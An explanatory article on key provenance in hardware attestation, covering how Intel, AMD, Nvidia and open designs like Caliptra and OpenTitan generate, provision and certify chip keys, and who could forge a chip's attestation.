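# Key provenance in hardware attestation: who makes and keeps the keys, and who could forge a chip's signature

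## How a chip proves what software it is running

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about itself and the software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to trust the machine. Cloud companies and AI services use it to reassure customers about computers they will never see. Each chip signs with its own private key, and the recipient accepts the signature because the chip's manufacturer has issued a certificate for that key.

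Attestation therefore depends on how manufacturers handle keys. Anyone who obtains a copy of a chip's key, or gets a certificate for their own key, can sign false statements without the chip. Key provenance is where a key originated, who generated it, and who could have copied it before it reached the chip. Key custody is who holds a secret or a signing key now, and under what controls.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

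Attestation needs little cryptography beyond what protects an ordinary website. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. A 48-byte digest can therefore identify an entire operating system.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and hands out the public key. Signing combines the private key with a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. A successful check shows only that someone or something with access to the private key signed the message, not where the key was at the time or how many copies of it exist.

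Few people know a given chip's public key in advance, so they get it from a certificate. This is a short signed document in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to a named subject, such as one particular processor. A higher authority may have certified the CA's key, and so on up to a root key, which signs its own certificate. Together these certificates form a certificate chain. No higher authority certifies the root key, so anyone checking the chain must already have an authentic copy of it. A CA can withdraw a certificate before it expires by adding it to a revocation list.

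The root key is a root of trust, meaning a component or key that people trust without checking and use to check the rest. The hardware and built-in firmware that examine the chip's software are another. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the vocabulary that most engineers in this field use. It reserves "root of trust" for components that someone has to vouch for because they produce no evidence about themselves.

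### What a trusted execution environment is for

On a conventional cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones, can read and change everything in a customer's memory. So can an employee with sufficient privileges. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes these as administrative controls that do not remove the exposure.

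A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to isolate code and data from the machine's owner. The current server designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. In AMD's version, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and can switch it off, but can read only encrypted data from the virtual machine's memory. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so Nvidia has added a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts the link between the GPU and the main processor.

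This protection helps customers only if they can tell that it is on. A dishonest operator could run a customer's program unencrypted and claim otherwise, or alter the program before loading it. Attestation is designed to expose both kinds of cheating.

### One attestation, step by step

In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the attester produces evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. The same software often does the last two jobs, so "verifier" here covers both. AMD's scheme, as Asad and colleagues describe it, is a good example of the mechanism.

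The chip takes its measurement first, before anyone has asked for it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded. As the hypervisor loads a virtual machine page by page, the Secure Processor updates a running digest:

new digest = SHA-384 (old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its access permissions)

Each value includes the one before, so changing a single byte changes the final result, and so does loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel, its start-up files and command line, and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover programs that the machine loads from disk or downloads later. Designers can cover these by putting the expected hash of each later stage inside an earlier one that the chip has measured, but they can easily miss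 something. Gloria Z (2026) gives an example in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sheцites an audit of WhatsApp's system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which discussed at length settings and environment variables that affected behaviour but were not measured.

Next the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The software in the virtual machine passes it to the Secure Processor, which places it in a free 64-byte field of the attestation report, next to the measurement and the security versions (numbers showing how up to date the chip's firmware is). The Secure Processor then signs the whole report, about a kilobyte, with the attestation key, which AMD derives from secrets fused into the individual chip. The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old report,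 because an old report would not contain the new nonce. The measurement still dates from launch, so if attackers broke into the virtual machine an hour later, the chip would correctly report the same launch measurement.

The verifier now confirms that AMD's root key signed the certificate of an intermediate key, that the intermediate key signed the chip's certificate, and that neither certificate has expired or appears on a revocation list. It must compare the root key with a copy it already holds, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one. It then checks the report's signature against the chip's public key. Finally, it checks that the nonce is the one it sent, debugging is off, the security version is recent enough, and the measurement equals an expected value. *EnclaveX* (2026) recorded a mean time of about 1.16 seconds for the whole exchange with an Intel virtual machine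 and an Nvidia H200 GPU.

A verifier with the source code can compute the expected value if the build process produces byte-for-byte identical output every time. Otherwise, the verifier has to trust the value a publisher provides. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards, makes the related point that a software hash means little until someone ties it to an audit or to code that others can inspect.

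### An AI chat service

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that no one, including Meta, can read the conversations. The service runs on a system that Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, latest version October 2026) describes in detail. A user might reasonably want proof of the promise before typing anything, and in this system the user's app acts as the verifier.

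The app opens a connection and includes a nonce in its first message. Inside the confidential virtual machine, a program called the attestation agent generates a new pair of keys for this session. It requests a report from the Secure Processor and puts two hashes in the free field, one of the session's public key and one of a bundle containing the nonce, the chip's certificates and some supporting proofs. The app checks the chip's signature on the report and follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, which Meta has built into the app. It also checks that the hash in the report matches the session key the app received. Without this check, an operator could relay a good report from one machine while decrypting the messages on another. The app sends the user's message, encrypted for that session, only after these checks pass.

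Meta's updates would soon make a fixed list of expected measurements out of date, so the app checks for a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that Meta entered the measurement in a log that Cloudflare keeps. Meta promises to release the corresponding binaries to eligible researchers, but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. "Published code" therefore means code that outside specialists can examine, and users rely on those specialists to have examined it. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, is one of the groups that have reviewed the design and the attestation code.

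While starting up, the confidential virtual machine checks the Nvidia GPU's own signed report, compares the firmware with Nvidia's reference values, and shuts down if they disagree. The app's list of checks includes no Nvidia signature. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that also leaves the GPU check to software that users have already attested. This is a sensible way to save work, but someone able to forge the main processor's report would need nothing from Nvidia, because the software that was supposed to inspect the GPU would not have to run at all.

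### The companies at the top of the chain

All this depends on very few root keys. Gloria Z names the certificate authorities of AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and most confidential computing on general-purpose servers relies on one or two of them. Meta's service uses AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs. The other common pairing for AI work combines an Intel TDX report, which Intel calls a quote, with a report from an Nvidia GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested systems with this pairing.

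Many people now depend on these companies, mostly without knowing it. Hui (2026), presenting Meta's system at a conference in June, called it one of the first large-scale applications of confidential computing. Gloria Z says private AI services from Apple, Google and the start-up Tinfoil are also in production. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Tencent rent out confidential virtual machines, some on AMD and Intel processors and some on custom hardware.

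When one company makes the chip and another runs the data centre, the two would have to collude to deceive a customer. The Trusted Computing Group treats this separation as a reason for confidence, but concedes that it becomes less clear-cut as cloud providers make more of their own chips.

### What a valid report establishes

Suppose that every check in the chat example succeeds. On the AMD side, the app has verified three signatures: the root key's on the intermediate certificate, the intermediate key's on the chip's certificate, and the chip key's on the report. The app verifies all three by calculating on bytes, without examining a chip. If the cryptography is sound, the signatures establish that **someone or something holding a private key certified under AMD's root signed the report after the app chose its nonce.** People go further and infer that a genuine AMD processor is running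 the logged code, in confidential mode, at the other end of the connection.

The inference also requires that the private key exists inside the chip and nowhere else, that AMD has certified only keys that sit in genuine chips, and that the chip's firmware measures correctly and signs only what it has measured. The verifier cannot confirm any of this from a certificate. Birkholz and colleagues give as an example of an endorsement a manufacturer's certificate for a key whose private half is "only known inside the device's hardware", but the verifier has to take that claim about the private half on trust.

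*EnclaveX* illustrates that the check depends on the key. Its experiments ran on a pre-production Intel machine. The processor was real and did run the software, but Intel's verification library could not verify the quote, because pre-production quotes chain to a different root key from the one in the library. By the same logic, a quote signed with the right key would pass even if no chip had produced it. Gloria Z concludes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement.

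Specialists know this and usually assume it away. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody can make a TEE sign false claims and that the system for certifying hardware keys is secure. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes extensive measures to remove the need to trust the software developer, but still relies on trust in the chip vendor's certificates. Meta believes that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors, which it rules out of scope. Meta's document also lists malicious insiders at vendors among the threats, but answers them only with general precautions such as tracking new vulnerabilities and limiting how far anyone can single out a particular user.

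A WhatsApp user whose main worry is Meta can be fairly comfortable trusting the chipmaker. Asad and colleagues argue that a customer who once had to trust a cloud provider's entire staff and software now has to trust mainly AMD, which is a smaller commitment and easier to understand. They are less careful when they say a report proves that it came from genuine AMD hardware, since under their own threat model that depends on AMD's key management. They also cite researchers who extracted the secret behind the attestation keys from an earlier generation of AMD server chips. Trusting the chipmaker is much harder to accept when the parties are governments and one of them has influence over it.

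*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE, but that this would not necessarily let them decrypt data that a real TEE already holds. They would have to get the fake onto the network and wait for people to connect. In the chat example, they could then read new messages if the fake also got past Meta's other defences, which include logging chip certificates and the identities of authorised hosts.

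Birkholz and colleagues trace the weakness to the factory. Attackers who compromise the process that puts attestation keys into devices can forge evidence, however carefully the verifier checks it. The way the verifier gets the right keys for checking signatures is also "critical to the secure operation" of the system, Birkholz and colleagues write, but their architecture does not standardise it.

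## How a secret key gets into a chip

An attestation key usually starts from a secret random number of 256 bits or more. Provisioning means putting that number into a chip, or recording one that the chip generated, and issuing a certificate for the resulting key.

Several companies help produce a chip. The vendor designs the circuit. A foundry makes silicon wafers that each carry many copies of it, and someone tests the copies while they are still on the wafer. Then a contract factory, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), often cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them again. Intel and AMD have their own arrangements, but two open-source projects publish theirs in detail. Caliptra, which began in the Open Compute Project and now belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, is a small security block that designers build into larger data-centre chips. OpenTitan is a design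 for a security chip.

### Fuses

Many chips keep the secret in fuses, a form of storage that the factory can program only once. A common type is a microscopic strip of metal or silicon. Blowing the fuse with a strong current permanently raises its resistance, and the chip reads high and low resistance as the two values of a bit. On some devices, blowing a fuse takes a voltage that is not normally present, so software cannot do it, as Richardson (2026) notes in a draft taxonomy of manufacturers' keys for the Internet Research Task Force. An attacker with an external high-voltage probe might blow a few more fuses, but the chip would then probably no longer boot.

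This makes fuses hard to rewrite, but they may still be readable. A laboratory can open the package and examine them, and the value is also exposed on its way from the fuses to the circuit that uses it, so designers often store the secret in encrypted form. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, the fuses hold the encrypted secret. When the chip powers on, the hardware decrypts the secret with a built-in "obfuscation key", uses it to derive further keys in a store that software cannot read, and then erases the decrypted secret.

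The factory can fuse a random number into the chip without encrypting anything. The chip runs its decryption circuit on that number and uses the output, which is just as random, as the device secret. A factory worker who sees or even chooses the fused number still does not know the device secret without the obfuscation key.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* says designers should wire the 256-bit key that decrypts the fuses into the circuit just before they send the finished design to the foundry, unless the chip derives the key from its own manufacturing variation (a physical unclonable function, or PUF). A wired-in key is the same in every chip made from the same design, and the company decides whether to change it between revisions. The designers who inserted the key could know it, and so could the foundry, which needs the complete layout to make the chip. Encrypted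 fuses therefore protect well against a thief with one chip and a microscope, but poorly against someone who has both the fuse values and the design.

### Three ways to provision a secret

A vendor can generate the secret in a hardware security module (HSM) and then inject it into the chip. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. It has a good source of randomness, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* adds that it produces secrets much faster than an OpenTitan chip can. Richardson notes that this method also appeals to production managers, because a factory that knows the keys in advance can get the certificates in advance too, so the assembly line never has to wait for the certificate authority.

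The drawback of injection is that the secret exists outside the chip. Whoever controls the HSM could copy it at the moment of generation, and anyone with access to a stored batch could copy it later. The secret may also be exposed on the way to the chip. A new chip often contains no key to encrypt the delivery with, so, as Richardson says, factories may have to send the secret unencrypted over an isolated cable. Compromised test equipment could then record it. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a way to avoid this exposure. The chip generates a temporary key pair and sends out the public half, the HSM's server encrypts the device secrets with it, and the test machine relays a message it cannot decrypt. This protects the secrets from the test machine, but not from whoever programs the server.

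With on-chip generation, the chip computes a key pair from its own random number and exports only the public key. *Use cases and rationale*, part of the attestation documentation from chip designer Arm, says this gives strong assurance that only the device knows its private key, provided that the random number generator is unpredictable and the storage is isolated and tamper-proof. If the generator is poor, an attacker may be able to work out the private key without touching the chip, and Richardson cites a survey of public keys that led to private keys being worked out this way. Caliptra's designers also allow the chip to combine its own random number with a value from the factory. A weak generator then does less damage, and a factory that knows its own value still doesn't know the chip's random number.

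A secret generated on the chip could also be copied before the chip leaves the factory. CHIPS Alliance requires designers to disable any debugging route to the fuses once a chip reaches its production state, which suggests that such routes may exist earlier. The software that generates the secret could also leak it. In OpenTitan, the test machine loads a signed program that generates the secret, so whoever controls the signing key could sign a program that also exports a copy. In Caliptra, the secret is generated by the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs. The ROM is fixed in the silicon, so adding an export would require making a different chip.

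A vendor can also make that copy on purpose. After the chip generates its secret, the vendor reads and records it before closing the debug route. The vendor can then calculate the chip's keys at any later time and certify them without having the chip. Richardson describes a similar method, in which a chip supplier programs a random seed of at least 256 bits into each chip and gives the device maker a copy, often by courier. The chip and the device maker run the same calculation on the seed and get the same key pair. The device maker then certifies the public key and is supposed to destroy the private one. Makers of TPMs, the security chips in many PCs, use the same mechanism.

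Here the supplier, the device maker and the courier could all copy the secret. Richardson considers the transfer of seeds the weakest link, but stored records of the secrets may matter more in the long run. With injection, each secret is exposed only briefly if the factory stores nothing, whereas a vendor that keeps a database leaves all of them open to theft, dishonest employees and court orders until it deletes the last copy.

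A verifier cannot tell which method the vendor used. The main Caliptra specification requires a device's certificate to include its serial number, its public key, what the key may sign and how long the certificate lasts, but does not require it to record where the secret came from.

### Caliptra's factory flow

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the steps that turn blank silicon into a finished product with a certificate. A circuit called the lifecycle controller keeps these steps in order. It records the chip's current state in fuses, so the chip can move forward to a new state but never back. Some moves also require a token, which works like a password.

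A new chip starts in the Raw state, with every fuse at zero and almost all debugging access closed. The tester (the automated test equipment and the people who run it) connects through the chip's debug port and moves the chip to a test state. Debugging access is then fully open so that the tester can find faulty chips while they are still on the wafer. The tester programs the tokens for later states and runs more tests. The design has eight pairs of unlocked and locked test states, so a factory can lock chips between rounds of testing, for example before shipping wafers to another site.

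The tester then uses a token to move the chip to the manufacturing state, programs hashes of the public keys that the chip will later use to check its firmware, and requests a device secret. The boot ROM, also specified in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation, confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state. It takes 512 bits from the internal random number generator, writes them into the fuses a word or two at a time, and triggers a final calculation that locks that part of the fuse memory against further writing. The ROM reports success or failure to the tester but does not send it the secret.

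Next the tester asks for a certificate signing request, a message used to ask a CA to certify a public key. The ROM decrypts the fused value to get the device secret, computes an intermediate secret from it, and erases the device secret. It then derives two key pairs from the intermediate secret, one for conventional elliptic-curve signatures and one for ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It prepares a request for each public key and signs it with the matching private key.

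The ROM then adds a tag to show that the requests came from a real chip. The tag is an HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as well as a message, so that only someone with the key can compute or check it:

tag = HMAC (request key, certificate request)

The tester reads the requests and the tag through the debug port and forwards them to an HSM, preferably on an isolated network, that holds one of the vendor's CA keys. The HSM recomputes the tag with its own copy of the request key and signs the certificates if the tags match. The tester can store the certificates in the product's permanent memory before moving the chip to its production state, which closes the debug port to anyone without an authorised signature. The device certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999, and the vendor cannot renew it.

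Either the vendor or the customer can certify a chip, depending on the commercial arrangement. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, describes three such arrangements. A company that makes chips for its own use runs the whole process. A vendor selling on the open market provisions the secret and certifies the chip itself. A vendor building chips for one particular customer programs the secrets and collects the certificate requests, but ships the chips without certificates, and the customer signs the requests when the chips arrive. This customer controls the CA, but still depends on the vendor not to have kept copies of the secrets.

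### Getting a fake device certified

Someone at a contract factory might try to obtain a real certificate for a key pair made on a laptop. Caliptra 1.0 did not fully prevent this. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker in the supply chain could impersonate a chip by sending the CA their own certificate request. The attacker could sign the request because they would have the private key from the pair they made.

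The HMAC tag in version 2 closes this gap if the tester only handles the messages. The tester can delay or repeat a chip's request, but cannot replace the public key in it without invalidating the tag. The CA key is also difficult to steal because it stays in the HSM, even when the HSM is on the contract factory's floor.

The protection depends on keeping the request key secret, and that key has the same weakness as the obfuscation key. Designers wire it in before the design goes to the foundry, so every chip made from that design contains it. CHIPS Alliance says designers should use a new request key for each project and must keep it secret. Anyone who learns the key, whether from the design files, the foundry's layout, the HSM's administrators or a dissected chip, can compute a valid tag for any public key. To obtain a certificate, they must also deliver their request to the HSM.

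A foundry that has the layout and a test house that has access to the HSM could therefore collude in a forgery that neither could carry out alone. OpenTitan's designers do not trust either company to keep device secrets or CA keys, but they do assume that the foundry will not collude with the test house to attack the function that authenticates chips, "although some mitigations are considered". They keep the details of that function confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much its security depends on this assumption. The assumption is plausible for two firms with reputations to protect, but less so if both are in a country whose government wants the forgery.

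The tag also doesn't protect a real chip whose secret someone else knows. Caliptra permits injection, and if the factory chooses the fused numbers, a genuine chip will still produce a genuine tag and receive a genuine certificate. But an employee who kept the chip's number and knows the obfuscation key can calculate its private key. A factory could also program one number into many chips, which would then share an identity. CHIPS Alliance strongly advises vendors to adopt policies against leaking these numbers, duplicating them and signing spurious certificates, but it leaves the policies to the vendors and asks for a statement of conformance as evidence.

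Other factory practices could make cheating easier to notice. In OpenTitan's process, the wafer test gives each chip an identifier, and an online service sends the expected identifiers to the provisioning server at the packaging site. The server later sends a central registry every certificate it has issued. An auditor could compare the registry with the expected identifiers and look for certificates that match no chip, although a forger who reused the identifier of a scrapped chip might escape notice.

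None of this stops the vendor, which runs the CA, from certifying whatever it likes. The Caliptra name doesn't guarantee good factory practice either. The main specification calls operational security during manufacturing critical but places it out of scope, and vendors don't have to follow the provisioning guide to use the trademark. A buyer can inspect the design of a Caliptra-based chip but has to ask the vendor about factory practices.

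### One secret, many keys

A chip does not normally use its fused secret to sign anything. If firmware could use the secret directly, a single bug might expose it for good, since nobody can replace the fuses. Caliptra follows a Trusted Computing Group standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which each stage of the boot process receives a different secret, calculated from the previous stage's secret and the code about to run:

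next secret = HMAC (current secret, hash of the next stage)

The calculation is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Each stage passes on the new secret but not its own. It also derives a key pair for the next stage from the new secret and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the measurement of the code.

In Caliptra, the boot ROM loads a small piece of firmware called the first mutable code, the first code that the vendor can update. This in turn loads the runtime firmware, which handles requests for attestation. If secret 0 is the one that the ROM holds when it is ready to load firmware, the two stages are:

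secret 1 = HMAC (secret 0, hash of the first mutable code + security state)

secret 2 = HMAC (secret 1, hash of the runtime firmware)

The security state includes whether debugging is on, so a chip in debug mode has different keys. The ROM certifies the key derived from secret 1, and the first mutable code uses that key to certify the one derived from secret 2. A verifier can follow the certificates from the vendor's CA down to the runtime firmware and compare the measurement at each stage with an expected value.

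When the vendor fixes a bug in the runtime firmware, the new version has a different hash, so secret 2 and its key pair change while secret 1 stays the same. An attacker who used the bug to steal the old secret 2 cannot calculate the new one, and a verifier can refuse certificates that list the old version. A bug in the first mutable code is more serious, because an attacker who steals secret 1 can calculate secret 2 for every possible runtime version. Fixing that code changes secret 1 and all the secrets and keys derived from it.

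DICE itself offers no way to recover if someone copied the device secret in the factory. Firmware hashes are not confidential and the formulas are public, so anyone with the secret can use an ordinary computer to repeat the chip's calculations for any firmware, past or future, and derive the same private keys. Caliptra lets buyers mix in their own randomness after delivery, partly to shut out attackers who copied the device secret earlier.

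### OpenTitan's creator and owner

OpenTitan distinguishes the silicon creator, the company that makes a chip, from the silicon owner, the organisation whose software runs on the chip. Each has its own identity key in the chip.

The Creator Identity originates at the factory, where the creator provisions root secrets by injecting them or having the chip generate them. The chip derives the identity key from these secrets, and the creator's CA normally certifies it. The key attests to the authenticity of the hardware and the configuration of the first two boot stages. The chip derives this key during boot only when it has to issue a new certificate for the owner's key, and it wipes the private key from memory before the owner's software starts.

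The Owner Identity is created when an owner takes control of the chip. Firmware on the chip replaces an owner secret with a new random value, and the chip derives the Owner Identity key from that value. The Creator Identity signs a certificate for the key. The owner can then have its own CA certify the same key, which gives the Owner Identity two certificate chains, one from the creator's CA through the Creator Identity and one directly from the owner's CA. OpenTitan expects an owner who switches to the second chain to record which Creator Identity goes with each Owner Identity, so that the owner can act if the creator revokes a chip's certificate.

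The owner still has to trust the creator when it first receives the chip, because it uses the Creator Identity to check that the chip is genuine. It also relies on the creator-signed boot stage to generate the owner secret properly. After that, the split limits what the creator can do. A creator that had kept the root secrets could invent an Owner Identity and sign a certificate for it. Verifiers using the creator's chain would accept that identity, but those using the owner's chain would reject it because the owner's CA never certified its key.

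An owner's certificate suits a company that wants to check its own machines. It is less useful to a cloud provider's customer, because the provider owns the chips and is the party the customer wants to check. The customer has to rely on the chip's creator instead.

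## What Intel, AMD and Nvidia hold

Intel says it keeps a copy of the secret behind each processor's attestation keys. AMD has not said whether it does, but its certificate service would be hard to run without one. Nvidia has described its keys only in outline. Some cloud companies also sign attestations with their own keys, so their customers have another root to trust.

### Intel's two fused secrets

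Intel's older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of a program, called an enclave. The newer TDX still uses an SGX enclave on the same machine to sign its attestation quotes, so the same keys support both.

Every SGX processor has two secrets in its fuses, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. The root provisioning key is the starting point for the keys used in attestation. The root seal key is the starting point for the keys that enclaves use to encrypt data before storing it outside the enclave, which Intel calls sealing.

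Intel generates the root provisioning key and keeps a copy. In slides for engineers, Intel (2015) said it creates a unique key for each processor, fuses it into the chip during manufacturing, and "maintains a database of these keys". The slides carry a warning that they cover products still in design, so on their own they would be weak evidence about today's processors. But *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) also states that Intel stores a copy of the key, and uses it to determine which attestation certificates to issue. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX attestation, also states that Intel generates the secret at a special facility and stores it. Intel has little reason to invent a fact that makes it a more attractive target, so this is about as well established as anything in the field.

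*key derivation*, a set of third-party notes on SGX, adds that Intel keeps all of these keys in secure databases. How the facility generates them is less clear, but Intel has chosen to inject the secrets and keep a record of them.

For the root seal key, by contrast, Intel says in a support article that it generates the key at random, burns it into the fuses, and then removes all traces of it from its systems. The article gives customers no way to check this. When a user called essencejay asked on Intel's forum how the key stays private from Intel, customer support repeated the assurance.

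*SinClave* and *key derivation* both say instead that the processor generates the seal key itself, and *SinClave* adds that Intel never learns it. Intel's wording suggests otherwise, because Intel would not need to remove traces of a key that never reached its systems. Intel's account deserves more weight because Intel runs the factory and the account is less flattering to the company. By that account, the key existed briefly outside the chip, and its secrecy depends on how thoroughly Intel erased it.

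Erasing the seal key helps protect stored data from Intel but doesn't limit Intel's power over attestation. Intel can calculate a processor's certified attestation keys in its own offices, so those keys cannot depend on a secret Intel no longer has.

### From Intel's root to a signed quote

The chain runs in this order:

root CA key → intermediate CA key → provisioning certification key → attestation key → quote

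Intel (2020) specifies the certificates. The SGX Root CA certificate is self-signed and lasts until the end of 2049. Intel uses the root key to certify two intermediate authorities for about 15 years each. The Processor CA issues certificates for single-processor servers, and the Platform CA issues them for multiprocessor servers. Each of these certificates lasts about seven years and covers one provisioning certification key (PCK).

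The PCK is the most important key in the scheme because it links a particular machine to Intel's authorities. On a single-processor server, the processor derives it from the root provisioning key and the security versions of its firmware and of a small Intel enclave. The PCK's certificate lists those versions, along with a 16-byte identifier for the machine. The processor therefore has a different PCK and certificate after an update that changes any of those versions.

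The quoting enclave generates the attestation key, and the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement that this key originated on genuine hardware. The quoting enclave can then sign quotes. Intel explains that the Provisioning Certification Enclave must carry Intel's signature because the processor gives only Intel-signed enclaves access to the PCK. Intel's enclave-signing key is therefore sensitive too. Someone who held it could sign a different enclave, run it on a real SGX machine, and have it use the PCK for other purposes.

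A Caliptra chip sends out a certificate request containing its public key, but an ordinary single-processor Intel machine does not need to, because Intel obtains the same PCK by repeating the processor's calculation with its stored copy of the root provisioning key. Intel then puts the public half in a certificate. According to Intel's documentation for its certificate service, an operator can request a certificate for a single-processor machine by sending the encrypted identifier and the version numbers, with no earlier registration. Cloud companies usually download certificates in bulk and cache them locally, so their running servers need not contact Intel.

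This helps when someone finds a security flaw after Intel has sold the chips. Intel releases new firmware with a higher security version, every updated processor computes a new PCK, and Intel can certify the new keys of all single-processor servers without receiving anything from them. *TEE* (Anati, 2016), a presentation by an Intel engineer, describes the derivation as a one-way function of the hardware's root key. A processor can compute the keys for its current firmware version and older ones, but not for newer ones. AMD uses a similar method, which the worked example below explains.

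In Intel's older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), processors signed anonymously as members of a group. Intel scheduled the scheme's attestation service to end on 2 April 2025.

### Servers with several Intel processors

Large servers often have two or more processors, and SGX requires them to share certain keys. No processor has another's fused secret, so the processors generate shared platform keys in the field when someone assembles the server, according to Intel. Each processor encrypts its copy under a key derived from its own fuses, and the server's start-up firmware stores the encrypted copies.

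At this point the server has random attestation secrets that Intel has never seen. But Intel's certificate service does not recognise them, so nobody can verify the server's quotes until the operator registers the server. The design requires a registration authority to check new servers, and Intel runs one.

Registration works as follows:

1. The processors put the platform keys into a file called the platform manifest, encrypted with the registration service's 3,072-bit RSA public key.
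2. They sign the manifest with registration keys derived from their fuses. Intel has already issued certificates for these registration keys.
3. The operator sends the manifest to Intel. The registration service decrypts the platform keys and checks that every processor is genuine and that Intel has not revoked it.
4. The service derives the public half of the server's PCK from the platform keys, and the Platform CA certifies it.

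The encryption protects the platform keys from the operator and the network, but Intel can read them. The processors could in principle have sent only a public key, as a Caliptra chip does. Sending the platform keys instead lets Intel calculate certificates for several security versions from one manifest, though the operator has to send an updated manifest after a later security update. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* acknowledges that Intel learns the keys and gives this as the reason a server can have only one registration service at a time.

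Whether Intel keeps a server's platform keys depends on how the operator first contacts Intel. If the operator registers the server directly, Intel stores the keys and can issue further certificates on request until the next security update requires a new manifest. If the operator instead sends the manifest with a certificate request, Intel says it discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK. The operator must then send a manifest with each new request and can no longer register that server directly.

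Intel records the choice in the CachedKeys field of the server's certificate. The field is "true" if Intel has stored the platform keys and "false" if it has not. This is unusual, since most attestation certificates don't record who else has the secret. A cautious verifier could accept only servers marked "false", to exclude those whose platform keys a thief could steal from Intel's storage.

The field is still only Intel's claim about its own behaviour. Someone who changed the registration service to keep every key could leave the field set to "false". Certificates for single-processor servers do not contain the field. Intel needs no manifest from those machines because it already has their root provisioning keys.

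The registration service holds another sensitive key. When an operator adds a processor to a registered server, the service uses this key to sign a membership certificate that authorises the new processor to receive the platform keys. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore influence which processors receive the platform keys, even if Intel has discarded its own copy of them.

### AMD's roots and chip keys

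AMD has a separate root for almost every generation of server processor. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers four products with the code names Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin, of which Siena shares Genoa's root. The chain is:

AMD Root Key → AMD SEV Key → Versioned Chip Endorsement Key → attestation report

The AMD Root Key is a 4,096-bit RSA key that signs the certificate of the AMD SEV Key, an intermediate key of the same type and size. Both certificates last 25 years. The intermediate key signs each chip's certificate, which lasts seven years. Milan and Turin chips have separate roots, which limits the damage if someone steals one, because a verifier that accepts only Turin machines doesn't need to trust Milan's root.

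The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK, signs the attestation report directly. It is an elliptic-curve key specific to one chip and one combination of firmware versions. Unlike Intel, AMD has no separate quoting enclave with its own attestation key, so its chain is one key shorter.

Operators and verifiers get certificates from AMD's Key Distribution System, a group of HSMs and servers with a public web address. They supply the product name, the chip's hardware identifier and its firmware version numbers. The service publishes no list of chips, and the IETF, an internet standards body, notes on its wiki that a caller must already know a chip's identifier. An outsider therefore cannot use the service to count the chips AMD has certified or to look for one that should not exist.

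AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so AMD cannot use one to revoke only a bad chip's certificate.

### Deriving AMD's keys with a chain of hashes

AMD wants each firmware version to have its own key, so that a bug in old firmware does not expose the keys for new firmware. The chip starts from one secret, called the seed, and applies a hash function repeatedly, so AMD does not need to fuse hundreds of separate secrets into every chip.

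Suppose that the firmware can have only four versions, numbered 0 to 3. The seed serves as the secret for version 3, and hashing it gives the secret for the version below:

secret 3 = seed

secret 2 = hash (secret 3)

secret 1 = hash (secret 2)

secret 0 = hash (secret 1)

A reader can try this with a calculator by replacing the hash function with a simple rule: square the number, divide by 3,233, and keep the remainder. With a seed of 2,000, the secrets are:

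| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The seed itself | 2,000 |
| 2 | Remainder of 4,000,000 ÷ 3,233 | 779 |
| 1 | Remainder of 606,841 ÷ 3,233 | 2,270 |
| 0 | Remainder of 5,152,900 ÷ 3,233 | 2,731 |

When the chip starts with version 1, its boot ROM calculates as far as 2,270, gives that number to the firmware, and erases 2,000 and 779. An attacker who exploits a bug in version 1 can steal 2,270, square it and take the remainder to get 2,731, the secret for version 0. To get the secret for version 2, the attacker would have to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2,270. A computer could quickly try all 3,233 possibilities, but with 256-bit secrets and a proper hash function there would be far too many to try.

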